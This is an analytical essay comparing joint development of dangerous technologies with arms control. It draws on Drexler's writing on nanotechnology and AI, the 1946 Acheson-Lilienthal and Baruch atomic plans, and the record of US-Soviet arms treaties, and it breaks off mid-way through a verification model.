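# Joint development of dangerous technologies by rival powers, compared with arms control

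## The argument that building together is easier than agreeing limits

Two rival states that fear the same technology can try to deal with the danger together through arms control or joint development. Arms control is an agreement between states that limits the development, testing, number, deployment or use of weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits on its defences against the other's missiles. In joint development, rivals design or build a technology together and share at least some of their tools, information or results. For example, an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz in 1975, using a mechanism that engineers from both countries had developed together.

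During the Cold War the superpowers put far more effort into arms control than into joint development. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler suggested in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that arms control may have been the harder of the two.

### Some terms

Verification means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement. It is easiest with things that are large, few and distinctive, such as missile silos, which a satellite can photograph. AI is harder to verify because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and existing measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong.

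Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. A nuclear reactor can supply a city with electricity and can also make plutonium for bombs, so the presence of a reactor does not by itself prove a violation.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state responds in kind, and both may end up worse off although neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage (summarised in Drexler 2025, *Coercive Cooperation*). The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look the same to other states.

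Relative gains are what one side gains compared with its rival. If a joint project is worth 10 to one partner and 14 to the other, both gain, but the first loses 4 relative to the second.

### Why Drexler ruled out a ban

Drexler's book was about nanotechnology, by which he meant molecule-sized machines, which he called assemblers, that would build things atom by atom. He expected some assemblers to be able to copy themselves. He also expected advanced AI, and thought an aggressive state could use the two technologies to conquer or exterminate its opponents.

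In chapter 12 Drexler considers the possible responses and finds most of them inadequate. If some researchers abstain, others will do the work. If a country bans the research at home, another country will take the lead, quite possibly a more repressive one. Stopping everyone by force would mean occupying states that have nuclear weapons. A secret crash programme would not stay secret, and the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could. A balance of power would be too fragile, because with fast-copying machines or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

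He took a verifiable worldwide ban more seriously, but gave two reasons why it would fail. One is that the ban would be hard to define. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can state what it forbids. But ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step brings medical, economic and military benefits. "No line defines a natural stopping point," he wrote, and he could not see how governments would negotiate one.

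Drexler's other reason was the size of the technology. Reactors and weapons systems are fairly big, so inspectors can at least keep a hidden force small, even if they cannot find everything. Inspectors could not limit microscopic machines or software in this way, and he thought that in the long run no one could be sure what a hacker in a basement was doing.

The point about definition has held up better than the point about size, at least for AI. Companies now train the most capable models in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but it is not clear how long that will help. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler notes that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, which would weaken any agreement based on counting chips.

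### Five claims about joint work

With a ban and a balance of power both in doubt, Drexler turned to what he called "Cooperative Development". The democracies and the Soviet bloc could stay level by developing the technologies together, "sharing our tools and information". He expected readers to reply that arms talks had already failed and that cooperation would be more complicated still. His answer runs together five claims:

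1. In arms control each side tries to hinder the other, which reinforces the rivalry. In joint work both sides have a shared goal, which tends to blur it.
2. Arms control divides each country internally, between groups that want limits and groups that exist to build arms. Joint work creates projects instead of destroying them, and so may cause less conflict at home.
3. Treaty talks turn on words, and each side has its own language and an incentive to twist meanings. Engineers share the language of mathematics and diagrams.
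4. Joint work has clear, visible results.
5. Technological cooperation had so far proved at least as easy as arms control, and perhaps easier, considering how much effort had gone into arms control.

Any of these could be true while the others are false, and the support for them is uneven.

Drexler's example of a shared goal is the joint spaceflight of the mid-1970s, after which the two governments made tentative plans for a joint space station. By his own account, those plans lasted "until political tensions grew". Working together may improve relations between rivals, but it is equally possible that rivals work together when relations have already improved and stop when they sour. One successful flight is consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require a project that continued while relations were bad.

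The reasoning behind the claim about domestic politics is sound. A treaty that cancels a missile takes work away from a factory, a laboratory and a branch of the armed forces, whose people are well organised and know exactly what they stand to lose. A joint project gives them work. However, governments also employ people to guard secrets, and they lose from joint work. Such projects divided Americans even after the Soviet Union had broken up. In about 1992, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* proposed putting Russian military laboratories to work with American ones on fusion energy and other research. The think tank complained that officials at the Pentagon and the National Security Council had so far blocked every far-reaching venture of this kind.

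There is direct evidence that differences in terminology caused confusion in arms negotiations. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, written after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, deals with ambiguities in the negotiating record. Some passages looked like Soviet attempts to restrict work on space weapons long before anyone had built even a model. The CIA's analysts thought this was mostly because Soviet negotiators had described stages of American weapons development in Soviet terms, which meant different things in the two countries.

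This only partly supports Drexler. He stressed the incentive to twist meanings, but the analysts mostly found honest differences in meaning, and the terms that differed were about engineering work. Two teams can share the equations for a docking mechanism and still define "prototype" or "test" differently. Joint projects also start with a contract, which has to settle in ordinary language who pays, who owns the results and who may enter which building.

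Joint projects have a political advantage over treaties because their results are easier to see. Voters can watch two spacecraft dock, whereas a treaty succeeds largely by preventing weapons from being built. But governments tend to hide whatever gives them a military edge, so the most visible projects are likely to matter least to either side's defence.

The remaining claim, about the record, is the only one of the five that makes a direct comparison. Drexler gives no count, and besides the spaceflight he mentions years of other joint projects and technical exchanges "in space or on the ground" without naming them. He also compares unlike things. A docking and a missile treaty that each took a few years may have required the same effort, but the treaty constrained the weapons on which each side's survival depended. Showing that cooperation is easier would require comparing a project and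 a treaty with similar stakes.

### Inspection as close as cooperation

Drexler also made an argument that does not depend on the record. To verify a ban on AI or nanotechnology, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and intimately. He wrote that this would be "a relationship as close as the most thorough cooperation imaginable".

If he is right, a ban loses its usual attraction. Governments often prefer limits to joint work because limits seem to let them keep their secrets. Under a ban of this kind they would have to open their laboratories anyway, and would not get the technology in return. Gubrud, who has written on nanotechnology and security, also thinks limits would demand a lot of states. In a text in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he argues that states could design arms control and verification regimes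 for the technology, but that these would need unprecedented cooperation and restraint and would be liable to collapse if the states kept challenging each other.

The two routes may be less alike than Drexler suggests, though. An inspector needs to learn that a laboratory is not doing something, while a partner needs to learn how to do it. In the notes to the chapter, Drexler himself distinguishes knowing what a device cannot do from knowing how to make it, and he suggests that some forms of inspection could reveal the first without the second. If such inspection works, a ban requires much less openness than full cooperation.

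Inspectors with access to every laboratory in a country would also need to know which experiments the treaty forbids, and Drexler himself thought no one could specify them. Joint development avoids this problem because the partners only have to agree on what to build next.

### The two gunmen

Immediately after making the case for cooperation, Drexler asked what it would accomplish, and his answer was discouraging. He did not propose that the superpowers build everything together, though the passage could easily be read that way.

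Joint development might keep the two sides equal without making them safe. He imagines two evenly matched gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn. Whoever fires first removes the threat, so each has a reason to fire and to fear that the other will. A standoff is stable when neither side can gain by striking first, and a balance of power does not provide that. A careless joint programme would give both sides "fearsome weapons" but no defence against them. It would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

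Sharing a technology equally changes neither of Jervis's conditions. A technology that favours attack before the partners share it still favours attack afterwards.

Drexler's remedy was the active shield, his term for an automated defence that cannot be used to attack. His example was a space-based system that would fire only on a mass launch of missiles. It could not blockade a country or destroy individual satellites, and its builders could even make it unable to tell whose missiles it was firing on. He thought rivals might build such shields jointly while minimizing technology transfer, the passing of useful technical knowledge or equipment from one side to the other, whether intended or not. Alternatively, the democracies might build the shields alone and let others inspect the key designs and components.

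He wanted no parity in AI and assemblers, the technologies underlying the shields. He argued that the democracies, which led in software and biotechnology, should stay far enough ahead to proceed with caution. "Technological balance will not work, and we cannot afford to give up our lead," he wrote. He thought they should invite the Soviet Union to take part, because even a refused invitation would reassure it somewhat, and accepting would give it a public stake in success. But if the democracies were strong and threatened no government's control of its own territory, they could "probably do without cooperation, if necessary".

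This is hard to reconcile with the previous chapter, where Drexler wrote that if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, the leading power would probably use its strength to stop any opponent from catching up. A Soviet planner who read both chapters would have found an invitation to join a project and a forecast of permanent subordination. Drexler acknowledged that keeping the lead made a nonthreatening posture "doubly difficult". He proposed making the institutions in charge as open as possible and giving their aims so much inertia that opponents could rely on them, but he did not say how a government would do this.

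In 1986, Drexler argued that joint development is no harder to arrange than arms control. He did not claim that it would be enough or that it should be the main plan.

### What Drexler wrote later

Five years later, Drexler and his co-authors described in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* how cooperation might break down even among long-standing allies at peace. In their scenario, a Japanese government laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods private for commercial reasons. Europe and then the United States do the same. Quarrels over trade in older goods "poison cooperation" on the new technology, and military planners begin to study what their allies could do. An arms race starts, even though the engineers share a mathematical language as much as any engineers do.

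Drexler, now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe according to his *About the Author* page, has since returned to the subject with AI in mind. His recent essays keep only part of his 1986 position.

Drexler no longer advises holding on to the lead. He now argues that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, since no state knows how fast the technology will move, what its rivals have, or what they have stolen. Even gaining such confidence would be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing might strike first. He recommends small joint steps on verification methods, safety standards and defensive uses, which governments can take without giving up their present positions.

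Drexler has also changed his mind about verification. In 1986 he wrote that ordinary verification would not work. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he expects AI to make new kinds possible, including arrangements that reveal agreed facts about a weapons system and keep the rest secret. He accepts that states will go on competing for now, but he hopes analysts will prepare plans for a late "pivot", in which rivals jointly deploy defensive systems on a very large scale and confirm that the systems are only defensive.

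*Coercive Cooperation* keeps the active shield and the claim about domestic politics. Its proposed transition would redirect the arms race towards defence instead of stopping it, and would give arms manufacturers, intelligence agencies and military laboratories larger roles. But it drops the shared workshop, so rivals would coordinate on defences and verification while each develops its own AI.

Drexler sets out the choice as a game between two states, A and B. Each can cooperate on defence or try to dominate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff:

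| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

If both states seek domination, one wins and the other loses, and neither knows in advance which it will be. If A expects to win with probability *p*, the race is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100, to A. This exceeds the 95 that A would get from mutual cooperation only if *p* is greater than 0.975, so A would have to be almost certain of winning to prefer the race.

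But with the same numbers, A does better by seeking domination whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A gets −100 by cooperating, so any option with a chance of winning is better. B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a result that both dislike. Drexler writes that states would choose cooperation given "mutual confidence". The argument depends almost entirely on that condition, which requires each side to be able to see that the other has not secretly switched to seeking domination.

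### Two objections

In Drexler's table, the two cooperating states gain the same amount. Real projects seldom divide gains so evenly, and some scholars of international relations think states care most about how the gains are divided. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued against colleagues who believed that international institutions could help states work together. In the passages Lieshout quotes, Grieco argues that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit a joint arrangement if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gains are large. No authority above states protects them, so each has to worry about what a stronger partner may do later.

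A simple formula shows how this works. Let *V* be a state's own gain, *W* its partner's gain and *k* the weight that it puts on falling behind. The value of the project to the state is then

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

With the earlier figures of 10 and 14, *U* is 10 − 4*k*, so if *k* is above 2.5, the state will refuse a project that would have made it richer. *k* should be small if the partner cannot turn its advantage into force, as with a better telescope, and large if it can. It should also be larger between two superpowers than among many states, where no single rival matters as much. Drexler was writing about weapons-grade technology and two superpowers, the combination least favourable to joint development.

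A shared goal does not remove this problem, and joint development may make it worse, because a state that leaves a joint project cannot take back what its rival has learned, whereas a state that leaves a treaty can start building again.

Drexler's reply, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is that AI could make the world's resources perhaps a thousand times larger, and that the size of a state's share would then matter much less. He assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the last. A thousandfold increase is roughly ten doublings, while moving from 50% to 90% of the total is less than one. On that assumption, it would be foolish to risk the growth for a bigger share. This argument addresses greed, but the states Grieco describes are motivated by fear. Drexler concedes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and he relies on verification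 and defence for that.

The other objection concerns the evidence. Perhaps joint projects have been easy to arrange because little was at stake in them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raised the equivalent doubt about treaties. Other researchers had been encouraged to find that states mostly keep their international agreements with little enforcement. Downs and his colleagues accepted this finding but argued that states often comply because they have written agreements that require little of them. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, similarly describes governments as cautious about commitments and many of their treaties as "shallow", meaning that they more or less enshrine the status quo.

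Governments choose their joint projects. If they choose ones that give nothing important away, the projects will go smoothly, but their success will be very weak evidence of how a joint weapons laboratory would fare. Drexler's leading example is a spaceflight, and he wanted to draw conclusions from it about machines that he thought could end human life.

The objection applies to both sides of his comparison. Shallow treaties are also easy to agree, and it would be unfair to compare the hardest arms talks with the easiest joint projects. In each case, it matters whether the partners shared something that either could have used against the other, and whether they did anything together that they would not have done anyway.

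## The 1946 plan for an international atomic development authority

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States formally proposed joint development of the most dangerous technology then known. It offered to hand over its atomic plants, and eventually its knowledge of the bomb, to an international body that would do all dangerous nuclear work on behalf of every country. The plan failed completely. The stakes were clearly high, so the objection that joint projects are easy only because they matter little does not apply to this case.

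In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would seek international control of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired it. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the board proposed an Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

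### Why the board gave up on inspection

The consultants started with the common idea at the time that nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They unanimously abandoned it because most of the steps from uranium ore to electricity are also steps to a bomb. An inspector at a lawful mine or reactor would therefore have to find out what the owner meant to do with the product.

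The work would also have been enormous. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for separating uranium isotopes would need 300 inspectors. They would have had to check people as well as instruments and accounts, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also doubted that able people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

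Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind. The board pointed out that an inspector unaware of a new process would not know what kind of factory to look for. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were huge and used vast amounts of power, but the laws of physics did not require a separation plant to be that large or use that much power.

Finally, the board thought that a ban policed only by inspectors would increase the suspicion it was supposed to relieve. Every inspection would publicly cast doubt on a nation's good faith, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start a secret programme of its own. The board concluded that the inspecting body should do the dangerous work itself. This went further than Drexler's argument, forty years later, that verifying a ban would take as much intimacy as cooperating.

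### How the authority would have worked

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. Those problems were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning that material into weapons. The authority would have a monopoly on dangerous work, and nations and companies could do the rest.

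| Activity | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The authority |
| Enriching uranium and making plutonium | The authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and some supervision |
| Small research reactors | Nations and companies, under licence and very light inspection |
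| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Nations and companies, without limits on safety grounds |

Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element. The added isotope spoils the material as an explosive but not as a fuel, and ordinary chemistry cannot remove it. The licensed power reactors would have depended on fuel from the authority's plants. Those plants would have generated about as much power as the licensed reactors, so an international monopoly would have produced about half of the world's atomic power.

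The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Alex Wellerstein, a historian quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, traces this approach to Oppenheimer's belief that control could not depend on secrecy. People cannot unlearn the physics, but they need uranium to build a bomb with it. The board acknowledged that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

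Ownership by the authority would make verification much simpler. Under an ordinary ban, a national uranium mine is legal as long as its purpose is peaceful, and purposes are hard to check. Under the board's plan, any mine the authority did not own would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to establish that it existed. The board admitted that a state might hide one mine or one plant, but thought it impossible to hide the entire effort needed to produce a threatening number of bombs.

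To recognise a new route to the bomb, the authority would have to know as much as anyone trying to find one. The board therefore wanted it to do its own research, including research on explosives, and to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous work. Much of its inspection would happen during other work. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give the operators technical advice, and would see what was going on there. The board believed that a growing new industry would attract far better people than a police force could. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

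All the important American plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust its peaceful intentions or start secret programmes. The board proposed spreading plants and stockpiles across countries. It did not expect the authority to defend them, and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. Protection would come from balance, because if one state seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimates in its chapter on organisation that a state that seized its plants would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect a war.

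That estimate soon looked optimistic. Within two weeks of the report's release, twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a statement to correct public misunderstanding of denaturing. They thought a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and recover enough material for a significant number of bombs, but that significant production might be only months away if such plants already existed (State Department, 1946). The authority's own programme would have placed separation plants in several countries, so a state that seized one might have had much of what it needed.

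The plan would have left the countries that hosted the most dangerous plants within perhaps a year of a bomb, and relied on their rivals being equally close. Some of the host countries had no such plants in 1946.

### Baruch's additions

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the board's design, including the authority's research on explosives and the geographic spread of its plants. His main addition was punishment for violations of the agreement.

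The board had wanted clear danger signals that would give other nations time to act, and had left those nations to decide how to respond. Baruch wanted the treaty to define offences, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible". Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke this agreement. He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

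Removing the veto over punishment for violations might not have added much to anyone's security. If the Soviet Union or the United States had seized the plants on its territory, the others could probably have stopped it only by going to war, and no voting rule could make them fight. But the demand to remove the veto made agreement harder, because the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the United Nations, where it could expect to lose most votes.

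Baruch also specified when the United States would stop making bombs, which the board had left open. Under his proposal, it would stop production and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed dealing with the bombs first. According to a declassified American chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD, a convention would forbid the production and use of atomic weapons, and states would destroy their stocks within three months of ratifying it. Gromyko wanted each state to punish violators within its own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The Dutch delegate replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. *Atomic Energy*, also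 in Papers Past, reports that Gromyko answered at the end of July that the Security Council could impose sanctions too, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, traces one change in the Soviet position during the debate that followed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system. Stalin approved this on 9 November, but the Soviet government still wanted the ban first and still wanted its veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is therefore slightly too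 harsh in describing the exchange as "a debate in name only" in which neither side changed position at all.

At the end of December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its members concluded that a ban on atomic weapons was an essential part of control but could not provide effective safeguards by itself (Wilson Center, 1946). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued, but in November 1948 Soviet instructions still treated proposed production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, records that the Commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the discussions stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb by then.

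### Why the plan failed

The order of steps was an obstacle, even if both governments were sincere. Under the board's plan, the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it, and would turn to research on explosives last. The Soviet Union would have had to let in foreign geologists early, while the United States could keep its bombs until a later stage. The board reassured Americans that if the effort collapsed partway, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which a Soviet official could read as a reason to refuse.

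Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. According to the US Energy Department's history in OSTI's *International control*, American leaders regarded Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and were rapidly demobilising their own conventional forces. They were unwilling to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

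The board considered the schedule a matter for negotiation, because many schedules would lead to the same working system. It recognised that the timing might decide whether governments accepted the plan. Smaller steps might have helped, but some concessions could not be reversed. If the Soviet Union expelled the geologists, they would still know where its uranium was, and the United States could not take back technical knowledge it had shared. A country that destroyed its bombs could reverse that step, because it would still know how to make more.

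Molotov told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly. The plan would have preserved it during the transition but ended it once complete, and the board expected the monopoly to fade within five to twenty years in any case. Wu argues more persuasively that the American side relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. After the ten-to-nothing vote, Soviet leaders had reason to expect that they would be outvoted in an authority that could punish them without their consent.

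The Soviet Union objected to the plan's provisions on ownership, staging and enforcement, according to the physicist Goldberger in *The Future of Arms Control*. International ownership and a transition by stages were both central to the board's original plan. Some of the blame for the plan's failure has fallen on Baruch's terms, but removing his penalties would not have resolved the Soviet objections to ownership and staging.

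The remaining explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the Wilson Center's account, Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

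This evidence is strong but not conclusive. A government can start a weapons programme and still be willing to trade it away, and the United States was expanding its arsenal while offering to give it up. Gromyko also gave his verdict long afterwards, and he had argued the Soviet side. Still, none of the cables the Wilson Center describes suggests terms on which Stalin would have stopped.

Goldberger, writing in the late 1980s, called the plan a "truly grand opportunity" and its failure a tragedy. The Soviet papers make that view harder to accept. Stalin's decision was probably enough to defeat any version of the plan, and the American terms allowed him to refuse without admitting it. Even if he had been willing to make a deal, disagreement over the order of steps could still have ended the talks.

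### Joint development by treaty

The authority would have been both an arms control measure and a joint development project, so its failure cannot show which is easier. But it is evidence against some of the advantages Drexler claimed for joint development, such as less domestic conflict. The project would have taken Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos out of American control, threatening the same interests as a treaty that closed them.

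A shared technical language also settled little. The Commission's scientific and technical committee reported on the feasibility of control by October 1946, but the remaining disputes were about ownership, timing, penalties and votes. Before the partners could run a laboratory together, they needed a charter that defined "dangerous" and determined who could change the definition. The five consultants, who were very different men, had come to agree after weeks of studying the facts and expected others to do the same, but all five were Americans preparing an American proposal.

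The parties were also very unequal. The United States had the bombs, the plants and the experience, so it would be sharing technology and the Soviet Union would be receiving it. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed for the first discussions might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Negotiating therefore required some technology transfer before any joint work began. Relative to the other, the United States stood to lose most if the plan succeeded, and the Soviet Union if it broke down halfway.

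Some writers now want to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly of this kind. Rendall and colleagues think such proposals face some of the same obstacles as the atomic plan. An AI authority might also lack a lasting equivalent of uranium to control, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed.

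## US-Soviet arms talks and why they were slow

After the atomic talks stopped in 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals for general disarmament for more than a decade. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 but did not agree to limit their nuclear arsenals until 1972. They made progress by narrowing the subject. In January 1964 the United States suggested a freeze on long-range nuclear forces alone, and in November 1969 the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. When Drexler wrote that joint projects had proved at least as easy, he was comparing them with this effort.

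### The record

In the table, ABM stands for anti-ballistic missile, INF for intermediate-range nuclear forces and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. MBFR stands for mutual and balanced force reductions, the talks between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact about troops in central Europe.

| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | Approval in Washington | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (SALT I) | November 1969 | May 1972 | Senate, August 1972, 88–2 | 200 missile-defence interceptors each, later 100 |
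| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | November 1969 | May 1972 | Both houses, September 1972 | Five-year cap on land- and submarine-based missile launchers |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | No Senate vote | 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers each |
| MBFR | October 1973 | Never | None | Aimed at equal, lower troop numbers |
| INF | Late 1981 | December 1987 | Senate, May 1988, 93–5 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km |
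| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | Senate, October 1992, 93–6 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each |
| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | Senate, December 2010, 71–26 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each |

SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, SALT II more than six and START I nine. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks lasted over fifteen years, and when they closed, a British minister told Parliament that they had "failed to produce any agreement" (Hansard, 1989). Freedman, in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, blames governments for starting the talks for political purposes without a clear basis for a deal. The two alliances never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had.

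Drexler made his comparison at a low point in US-Soviet arms control. By 1986 the Senate had not approved a major arms treaty with the Soviet Union for 14 years, and that May President Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. He signed the INF Treaty 19 months later. The treaty was the first major arms pact the superpowers had ratified in 16 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves Major Arms Treaty in Time for Opening of Moscow Summit* (1988).

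Negotiators finished some later treaties quickly. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for such agreements, the two presidents agreed to seek START II in June 1992 and signed it the following January, although it never took effect. New START took about a year to negotiate. Talks went fastest when relations were good, so any comparison with joint projects depends heavily on which years it covers.

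### The end of the treaties

Most of these limits have now ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

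No negotiations have followed. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", because the subject needed "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. The same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without any result on arms control. In a change that may matter, President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

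### Events, unequal forces and new weapons

Some of the delay came from linkage, the practice of making cooperation in one field depend on a rival's conduct in another. In August 1968 the superpowers were about to announce a date for the first SALT meeting when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks started fifteen months late. President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. At the Reykjavik summit of 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, tied an INF deal to limits on missile defence, but dropped the condition a few months later.

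The two arsenals were also hard to compare. During SALT I the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, and larger ones, while the United States had more bombers and was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. The negotiators could not agree on which weapons counted as "strategic". According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Soviet side wanted to include any weapon able to reach the other side's territory. That definition would have counted American bombers based in Europe and left out Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe.

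Weapons technology kept advancing during the talks, and by the time diplomats had agreed how to count one kind of weapon, engineers had produced another. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads to the missiles they had. An essay in The New York Review of Books in early 1985 observed that new weapons had overshadowed each round of talks: missile defences in SALT I, multiple warheads and cruise missiles in SALT II, and then Reagan's plans for defences in space.

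### Openness and security

These difficulties explain delays better than failures. If an arms race is expensive for both sides, both should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't reach one is that each side fears the other will cheat secretly. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by letting the other side monitor it, and they ask why states so often refuse.

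One explanation is that inspections can reveal more than they are meant to. A visit to prove that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The palaces and security offices that the inspectors wanted to enter also held information about Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection because it would have revealed how few weapons Britain had. A CIA report of 1951 warned that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

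Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model with two states. B could arm in secret and A tries to watch it. In each period they divide whatever they are disputing, which is worth 1 per period. If the arrangement breaks down they enter a conflict, which can be a war or an arms race. In slightly simplified notation:

- *τ* is the chance in each period that A detects secret arming, and *λ* is the chance that the arming succeeds.
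- *k* is what the attempt costs B, and *δ* is how much the next period counts compared with this one.
- *S* is what the two sides together gain from a deal, compared with conflict.
- *N* is B's position once it is newly armed, and *P* is its position if A punishes it for cheating.

A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which keeps B honest:

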